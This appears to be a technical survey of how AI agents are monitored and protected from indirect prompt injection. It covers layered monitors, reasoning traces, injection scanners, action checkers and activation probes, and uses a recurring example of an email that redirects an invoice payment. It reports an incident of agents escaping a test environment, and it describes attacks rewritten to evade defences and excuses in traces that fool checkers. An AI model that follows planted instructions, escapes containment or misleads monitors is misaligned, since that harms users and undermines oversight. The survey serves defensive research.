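OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the company's own monitoring system, in which activation probes score every token a model produces and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. The investigators read the tool actions, whatever reasoning is available, and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the activity it covered. Probes use very little computation, so the later stages presumably account for most of this.

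An October update described the system's four layers, the first three of which read progressively more, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

| Layer | What it reads |
|---|---|
| Activation probes | The model's internal activity |
| AI reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| Investigating agent | Available transcripts across the whole task, plus evidence it gathers by running code |

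The probes favour recall over precision, as the first step of a cascade should. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. This lets the company estimate how much the probes miss, and gives it another chance to catch repeated misbehaviour. A single harmful act that the probes miss has a 5% chance of reaching the next layer. If they miss harmful acts in 20 separate pieces of activity, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%, provided that OpenAI samples each piece independently.

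OpenAI uses the AI reviewer without the probes for its most advanced training runs and internal coding agents. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to save space. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, because a single turn can last a long time.

OpenAI tested the system on a recording of the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI designed the system with this incident in mind, so detecting it is a modest test. A live case in September is better evidence.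 When a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither result shows how much the reasoning trace contributed, because the system also used activations and actions.

### Keeping traces useful, and who can read them

A developer might want to train a model to write harmless traces, especially if users can read them. But the model might learn to leave harmful thoughts out of the trace while still acting on them. The trace would then be safer to read but less useful for detecting harmful reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI, in training guidelines published in September, recommends that automated graders not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. A developer who follows this advice can still protect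 users by hiding or filtering the trace after the model has written it.

Hiding the trace also keeps it from outside monitors. It is no longer safe to assume that users can see a model's full traces, although Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all reasoning models showed them. When OpenAI compared its own models with others later that year, it used three outside models that gave access to full traces: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and Kimi K2 Thinking. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its traces and activations, but a customer using a closed model through an API may receive only a summary of the reasoning, or nothing.

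A summary *S* that the provider writes from the prompt and the trace can't contain more information about the coming response than the trace itself:

*I*(*Y*; *S* | *X*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *T* | *X*)

A summary may contain much less than the full reasoning if the summariser drops the one sentence that reveals a harmful plan. Summaries can also be missing. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra through the API, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. The institute warned that the same gap in ordinary use could undermine the monitoring it had planned for its own cyber evaluations.

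## Detecting injected instructions in agents

An injected instruction may not look harmful, so detectors for agents have to find other signs of an attack in the data the agent reads, the actions it takes, the reasoning it writes and its activations. Some detect the injected instruction itself, while others detect that the agent is following it.

### One email, four outcomes

The office worker from the opening example asks her agent to pay the print shop's latest invoice if it matches the order. The order gives the shop's account number, which ends in 3317. The agent opens the email, and one of four things happens.

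| Case | Scanner of incoming data | Checker of actions | Reader of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection: the email holds only the invoice, and the agent pays 3317 | pass | pass | pass |
| Injection ignored: the email also says to use account 9042, but the trace never mentions this and the agent pays 3317 | flag | pass | pass |
| Injection noticed and resisted: the trace remarks that the email is trying to change the account, and the agent pays 3317 | flag | pass | pass, but record the attempt |
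| Injection followed: the agent pays 9042 | flag | flag | flag, if the trace shows the switch |

The scanner is meant to detect whether an injection is present, and the action checker whether it succeeded. They disagree in the two middle rows, and both are correct, but a benchmark with a single "attack" label would mark one of them wrong.

Most injections an agent encounters may fail, so detecting an injection is different from detecting a successful attack. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, ran open-weight models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. Among runs that contained an injection, Qwen3-8B carried out the attacker's goal in 24.1% and GLM-5.2 in 0.4%. If a detector flagged exactly the runs that contained an injection, and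 an operator read each flag as a successful attack, these rates would be the detector's precision on each model.

Detecting an injection is useful even when the agent ignores it, because it reveals an attacker who might succeed later with different wording. But a system that discards any email in which it finds an injection also stops the agent from paying invoices it would have paid correctly despite the injection.

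### Scanning what the agent reads

A scanner checks each tool result, such as an email or a database record, for injected instructions before it reaches the agent. The system then drops whatever the scanner flags, or stops and asks a person. Scanners are the easiest defence to install because they require no change to the agent or its model. Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit includes one.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, re-evaluated 15 released detectors on the kind of text they would meet inside an agent. AgentDojo supplies the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the results, which had to be harmless because nobody had planted anything. Liu then put the benchmark's attacks into the simulated environment and repeated the same calls. Any result that differed from its clean version counted as injected. (Searching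 for the attack's exact wording would have missed some, because AgentDojo reformats long text.)

Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu added the attacks to product names because an outside seller could plausibly write those. The third test was BIPIA, an older benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to coding questions. The table shows recall at a false-positive rate of 1% on each test. The last column shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks in which the detector, at its default threshold, flags at least one tool result.

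| Detector | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

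PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA, and an earlier comparison that used BIPIA called it effective. On AgentDojo, at the default threshold, it catches about three-quarters of the injections but also flags a fifth of the harmless tool results. For example, when the user in one banking task asks the agent to change a password, the tool replies "Password updated." and PIGuard gives this harmless reply a score of 1.00. Because harmless results can score this high, reducing false alarms to 1% requires a threshold at which PIGuard catches only about 9 of the 432 injected results.

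False alarms also add up over a task. AgentDojo tasks have about 3.5 tool results each, and PIGuard flags 29.5% of results when no attack is present. If these errors were independent, PIGuard would stop 71% of harmless tasks. It stops 59.8%, so its errors cluster somewhat, but that is still too many for the agent to be useful. Even a false alarm rate of 1% per result could stop about one harmless task in 30.

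Training data explains much of the pattern. PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, but none of the attack strings in Liu's main BIPIA test. It also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks from its training set and 55.8% of those with other attacks. Training on the attack text did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs performed best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no copies of the benchmarks' attacks in the five agent-related datasets used to train it. Its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool results, which are what an agent's scanner has to read.

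A detector's rank by false alarms on AgentDojo was a good guide to its rank on τ-bench (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.67). For recall, the correlation was only 0.28 between these two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between AgentDojo and BIPIA. Before choosing a detector, an operator can therefore test candidates on harmless tool results, which every operator has in quantity, and get some indication of how they would rank by false alarms on other agents. Recall figures from someone else's benchmark are of little use for predicting how well a detector will catch injections elsewhere.

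Marking the source of the input can also help a detector that accepts such markers, as Sheltron does. When Liu marked τ-bench's results as tool output instead of "other", Sheltron's false-positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

Even good scanners missed many injections of some kinds. BIPIA includes injections that ask for an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA data, caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and the other approaches in that breakdown caught at most 20%. All of Liu's attacks came from fixed public templates, so attacks adapted to a particular detector would probably evade it more often. The 1% thresholds were also set on the same harmless data used for the results, which makes every detector in the table look better than it should.

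### Checking actions and whole runs

An action checker can ignore the email's wording and determine whether the payment is what the user wanted. In the invoice example, it needs only the order and the tool call to detect that the account numbers differ. But it can miss injections that succeed without an unusual action. If the user asks for a summary of her mail and an injected instruction makes the agent include a phishing link, the agent makes only the tool calls she expected, but its answer is harmful.

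Some attacks also take several steps that each look plausible on their own. To catch these, *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) uses a detector that reads the log of a whole run, including the tool, the agent's stated thought, the arguments and the result at each step. The detector also receives a description of the user's organisation and contacts, because forwarding a document to a colleague and sending it to a stranger can look the same in the log.

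A fixed language encoder turns each step into a vector. DriftNet adds four features that relate the step to the known contacts, and a network with under two million parameters processes the sequence. The network gives one verdict for the run and labels each step as benign, injection point, hijacked, or failed injection. If the agent reads the email at step 3 and pays the wrong account at step 5, the correct labels are benign, benign, injection point, benign, hijacked. If it reads the same email but pays the right account, step 3 becomes a failed injection and the run should pass. The failed injection label covers both middle rows of the four-case table because it doesn't depend on whether the agent noticed the attack.

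Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained and tested DriftNet on 12,536 runs, and no task template appeared in both the training and test sets. DriftNet reached an F1 of 0.983 on whole runs and found the exact injection point in 98.7% of attacked runs. They scored how well it identified the hijacked steps by dividing the number of steps in both the true and predicted sets by the number in at least one of them. If steps 4 to 6 were hijacked and a detector marked steps 5 to 7, the score would be 2/4, or 0.5. DriftNet averaged 0.979.

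DriftNet flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an attack. This is the most important result for distinguishing successful attacks from the mere presence of injected instructions, although zero out of 218 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%. DriftNet also flagged 2.9% of harmless runs written to look suspicious. It caught 93.2% of attacks in which the agent waited several steps before obeying, while a simpler detector based on surface features caught 17.1%.

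These scores are probably higher than an operator would see, because one generator produced all the runs and left regularities in them. A lookup using only the fictional user and organisation in each run classifies 86% of runs correctly. DriftNet's four contact features can't capture this pattern, but its text vectors might. The log also includes the agent's thoughts, so the results don't show how well detection would work from actions alone.

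DriftNet needs no access to the agent's model, so an operator can use it with a closed model if the logs include all the fields DriftNet reads. When run on a finished log, it can identify which steps the operator should undo, but it can't prevent them.

### Tracing an instruction to its source

An agent's reasoning trace can show which instructions it is about to follow. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes IntentGuard, a system that uses the trace to check where those instructions came from.

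1. It makes the guarded model list the instructions it intends to follow, once at the start of its reasoning and again at the end.
2. It compares each listed instruction with short, overlapping windows of the input to find the text it came from. Each window is half as long as the instruction, and the next one starts an eighth of that length further on.
3. If the source lies in untrusted data, the system asks the user to confirm, or hides the suspicious text and runs the model again.

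In the invoice example, the model might list "pay the print shop's invoice" and "use the account ending 9042". The first matches the user's message and the second matches the email, so IntentGuard stops only the second. If the agent is summarising an email that contains a professor's homework instructions, IntentGuard should ignore them because the agent doesn't plan to do the homework. A scanner that looks for anything resembling a command would flag those instructions.

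The second list matters because an attack may cause the model to change its plan while reasoning. When another language model kept rewriting attacks to get past the defence, about 30% succeeded against the first list alone, just under 20% against the second alone, and less than 10% against the two together. IntentGuard normally checks every instruction on either list, so it may also intervene when the model plans to obey an injection but then drops that plan.

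The next table shows how often attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded. PromptArmor is a defence in which a separate language model reads the incoming data and removes suspected injections. Mind2Web is a benchmark of tasks on real websites.

| Defence | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | AgentDojo, rewritten attacks | Mind2Web, fixed attacks | Mind2Web, rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 72.3% | 46.2% | 100.0% |
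| PromptArmor | 25.9% | 65.9% | 25.1% | 67.2% |
| IntentGuard | 4.3% | 9.2% | 5.2% | 8.5% |

IntentGuard raised no false alarms on harmless tasks in these tests, but it treats every instruction from untrusted data as malicious. A user who says "do everything on the list Maria emailed me" wants the agent to follow instructions from an email, and Kang and colleagues would require the user to mark that email as trusted.

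IntentGuard also depends on the model listing what it will do. Kang and colleagues compared the lists with what Qwen3-32B did on AgentDojo under the rewritten attacks. The figures are shares of all instructions, both users' and attackers'.

| | Not listed | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| Not carried out | 64.5% | 5.3% |
| Carried out | 10.9% | 19.3% |

The model's lists matched its behaviour for 83.8% of instructions, but much of that agreement comes from instructions it neither listed nor followed. The model did not list 36% of the instructions it followed (10.9 out of 30.2). Some of those came from the user, so 36% isn't the share of attacks that IntentGuard missed. Still, it means that an instruction's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model won't follow it.

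### Reconstructing an attack afterwards

Reasoning records are also useful once an operator knows something has gone wrong. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu et al., 2026) describes an agent that must download a software release and upload it to a repository. A planted instruction on the release page makes the agent register the attacker's access key, read the user's email, verify the account and clear its own memory. The agent continues the real task between these steps. An auditor who notices only the cleared memory needs to find the access key quickly, because the attacker can still use it.

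Clearing the memory takes no arguments and uses no data from earlier steps, so tracking data flow doesn't connect it to the web page. AgentTracer instead uses the agent's reasoning to identify what led to each decision, and links the calls accordingly. It then compares each call with what the user authorised and traces the suspicious call back to the outside text that started the chain.

Yao and colleagues measured the value of these links by replacing them with a graph that joined each call only to the next one in time. They tested both versions on 100 attacks hidden in logs with thousands of ordinary calls.

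| Links between tool calls | Attacks detected | Injection point found | Malicious calls recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the agent's reasoning | 98% | 91% | 90.3% |
| From the order of events | 78% | 74% | 58.5% |

Without the reasoning, AgentTracer still found the injection point in about three-quarters of cases, but it missed much of the attack that followed. Joining neighbouring calls is a crude substitute for the reasoning, so a better method based on calls alone might miss less. Yao and colleagues accept that reasoning can be unfaithful, so they keep a link only if it corresponds to a tool call that succeeded. This stops AgentTracer from treating a plan as an action, but it can't correct reasoning that misstates why the agent made a call.

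AgentTracer starts with a call that someone already considers suspicious, so its detection rate isn't comparable with that of a scanner that checks all traffic. When Yao and colleagues tried its authorisation test on harmless runs, it wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate links between calls (3.5%).

### Recognising an attack and acting on it

A trace that mentions an injection might belong to the third or fourth case in the invoice table. Dong and colleagues studied 634 turns in which the agent had just read an injection and an activation probe had detected it. A monitor sorted the traces by how the model dealt with the risk. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) report the shares for the two main failures, both measured on Qwen3-8B.

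| What the trace and the action showed | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| The model recognised the risk, but its action did nothing to defend against it | 47.0% |
| The trace contained no explicit discussion of the risk | 30.9% |
| Everything else, including successful defence | 22.1% (by subtraction) |

A monitor that treated any mention of the risk as resistance would therefore misclassify nearly half of these turns. It should instead check for a decision to refuse the planted instruction. When the trace contained effective defensive reasoning, the attack failed 92.9% of the time. These figures come from one small model and cover only the turns that the probe caught, so they may not hold for stronger models or for injections that the probe missed.

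### What activation probes detect

In Dong and colleagues' main experiment, the probes predicted whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. They read the guarded model's activations just before it started to write. The team trained them on 8 combinations of task type, attack and agent instructions, and tested them on combinations in which all three were new. For the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979. (AUROC is the chance that a positive example scores higher than a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

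Gupta and Tembey report that on Qwen3-8B, it was harder to predict whether an injection would succeed than to detect its presence. Probes trained to detect presence scored 0.959 to 0.976, while those trained to detect successful attacks scored 0.825 to 0.891. This makes sense because the injection is already in the input when the probe is applied, but the model still has to reason and choose an action.

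In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey tested whether different internal signals detect different things. They ran five methods on two models, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each model. To determine whether the model had obeyed each attack, they used two language-model judgements and a further review of doubtful cases. They then measured how well each method separated successful attacks from harmless inputs, and did the same for failed attacks.

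| Method and what it reads | Qwen: successful / failed | Gemma: successful / failed |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield: activations that differ between clean and injected inputs | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |
| J-Lens: attack-related concepts the model could put into words | 0.753 / 0.850 | 0.519 / 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker: attention moving from the user's task to the outside text | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
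| Role Confusion: outside text that looks like a system instruction inside the model | 0.822 / 0.631 | 0.802 / 0.757 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |

On both models, PIShield and J-Lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones, while the other three methods did the opposite. Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that a model can easily recognise and reject a blatant injection, whereas a subtle one may leave a weaker sign of recognition but draw more of the model's attention to the attacker's text. An operator who relied on PIShield with the Qwen model would get the clearest warnings about attacks that would have failed without intervention.

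Some of this pattern could come from how they built the attack set. To get more successful attacks, they replaced some failures with versions that added a sentence telling the model to treat the planted text as the controlling request. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successes (41%) on Gemma, so a method might be responding to the added sentence. They make up only 53 of 800 on Qwen, where the same split appears, so the added sentence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The team also adapted every method to a common prompt format, so the table doesn't rank the original systems.

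BASIS, another system that Gupta and Tembey discuss, allows a more direct comparison because it has one probe for whether an injection is present and another for whether it will succeed. The presence probe separated injected from clean inputs with an AUROC of 1.000. On a test containing only attacks, its AUROC for predicting which ones would succeed was 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the probe trained on success.

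### Whether the signal governs the action

A probe can detect information in the activations that the model isn't using to choose its next step. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Readable Before Actionable*, the second October study, by changing the activations. They first trained probes to tell whether a command was an instruction or only data. "Calculate 24 plus 76" is an instruction after "Execute this request" and data after "Summarize this note". On Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.924, even when quotation marks were linked to the opposite label from the one in training. A classifier that used only length, position, punctuation and formatting scored 0.508.

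The team then took pairs of requests that needed different tools, such as a weather service and a calculator. They copied part of the activations from one request (the donor) into the other. If *h* is the original vector, *h*<sub>D</sub> the donor's vector and *d* a vector of length 1 pointing from "data" to "instruction", the edited vector is

*h*′ = *h* + [*d* · (*h*<sub>D</sub> − *h*)] *d*

This changes only the component along *d*. If the component is −1 in the original and 4 in the donor, the edit adds 5 units along *d*.

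At layers 8 to 16, the edit never changed which of the two tools the model preferred. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the preference in 82% to 98% of cases, while copying everything except the component along *d* changed it in only 4% to 7%. The probes could already detect the distinction in earlier layers, so a layer where a detector works well may not be one where an intervention works. Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so the test shows only that tool choice is sensitive to this direction. It does not show that the model obeyed data because it had mistaken it for an instruction.

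Yu and colleagues also swapped complete activation vectors between AgentDojo runs where the attack succeeded and runs where it failed. When vectors from successful attacks were put into the failed ones, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 65.4% of those runs, compared with 6% to 8% under control edits. After the reverse swap, the agent still carried out the attacker's goal in 15.2% of the runs where the attack had originally succeeded. The vectors near the action therefore influence whether an attack succeeds, but a full swap transfers all the information in them, so this experiment can't identify which part is responsible.

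A signal that doesn't control an agent's actions can still be useful if the system responds to it. When their probe detects an injection, Dong and colleagues insert a short warning about planted instructions at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this cut attack success on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%, and the model completed 69.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 65.6% without the defence. Inserting the warning at every turn gave similar protection, but the model completed only 54.3% of harmless tasks. On Qwen3.5-9B, task completion fell from 93.8% to 88.2% with the probe-triggered version. A false alarm in this system only adds a warning, whereas a false alarm from a blocking scanner would delete an email. The tests did not include attacks that tried to fool the probe directly.

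### Whether an action checker should see the trace

Traces help with detection and investigation, but there is a case against showing them to the model that approves actions, because the attacker can influence what they contain. Suppose the agent has believed the email and writes, "The print shop has changed banks, so I should use the new account." A checker that sees only the user's request, the order and the proposed payment finds two different account numbers, but if it also reads the trace, it finds a sensible explanation for the mismatch.

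The agent's reasoning trace may faithfully report reasons that came from the attacker, so making traces more faithful would not remove the problem. A checker that reads the email is also vulnerable, because the planted text can include instructions for the checker as well as the agent.

PromptArmor's results indirectly support withholding the agent's trace from the checker. They suggest that checkers, which are language models, may not always be able to ignore an explanation they have read. On AgentDojo, PromptArmor's checker cut the success of fixed attacks by 45%, but that of rewritten attacks by only 9%. The support is indirect because this checker reads incoming untrusted data, not the agent's trace, and the rewritten attacks may have succeeded because they were better hidden, not because they persuaded it. A direct test would give the same checker the same actions with and without the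 trace.

Withholding the trace and the data can also deprive the checker of information it needs. If the user says "pay the bill in bill.txt", the payee appears only in the file, so a checker that hasn't seen the file can't distinguish a correct payment from a redirected one. AgentTracer takes from the file only the details that the user has allowed it to supply, here the payee and the amount. A live checker could receive the same two details without the surrounding prose or the agent's argument. This would stop the file from adding a new task, but the payee in the file could still be false. Detecting that would require an independent record, such as the supplier's known account number.

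Another option is to use the trace only to add flags, never to remove them. Suppose a checker that sees only requests and actions flags 90% of hijacked actions and 2% of legitimate ones. The table uses invented error rates to compare two ways of adding a second model that reads the trace.

| Role of the trace reader | Hijacked actions flagged | Legitimate actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2% |
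| Can cancel alarms: clears 80% of false ones, but also 30% of true ones | 63% | 0.4% |
| Can only add alarms: catches half of the missed attacks and flags 1% of the remaining legitimate actions | 95% | 3% |

The version that can cancel alarms is more pleasant to use, but an attacker who finds a more convincing excuse can lower the 63% further. In the version that can only add alarms, an excuse can at most stop the trace reader from adding any, which leaves the original 90%.

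Some defences test what caused an action without asking the agent to explain it. Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe one called MELON, which compares the agent's next action with and without the user's task. If the agent still tries to send money to account 9042 after the system removes the user's request, the instruction probably came from the data. The test requires control of the running agent, because you can't tell from a finished log what the agent would have done without the request.
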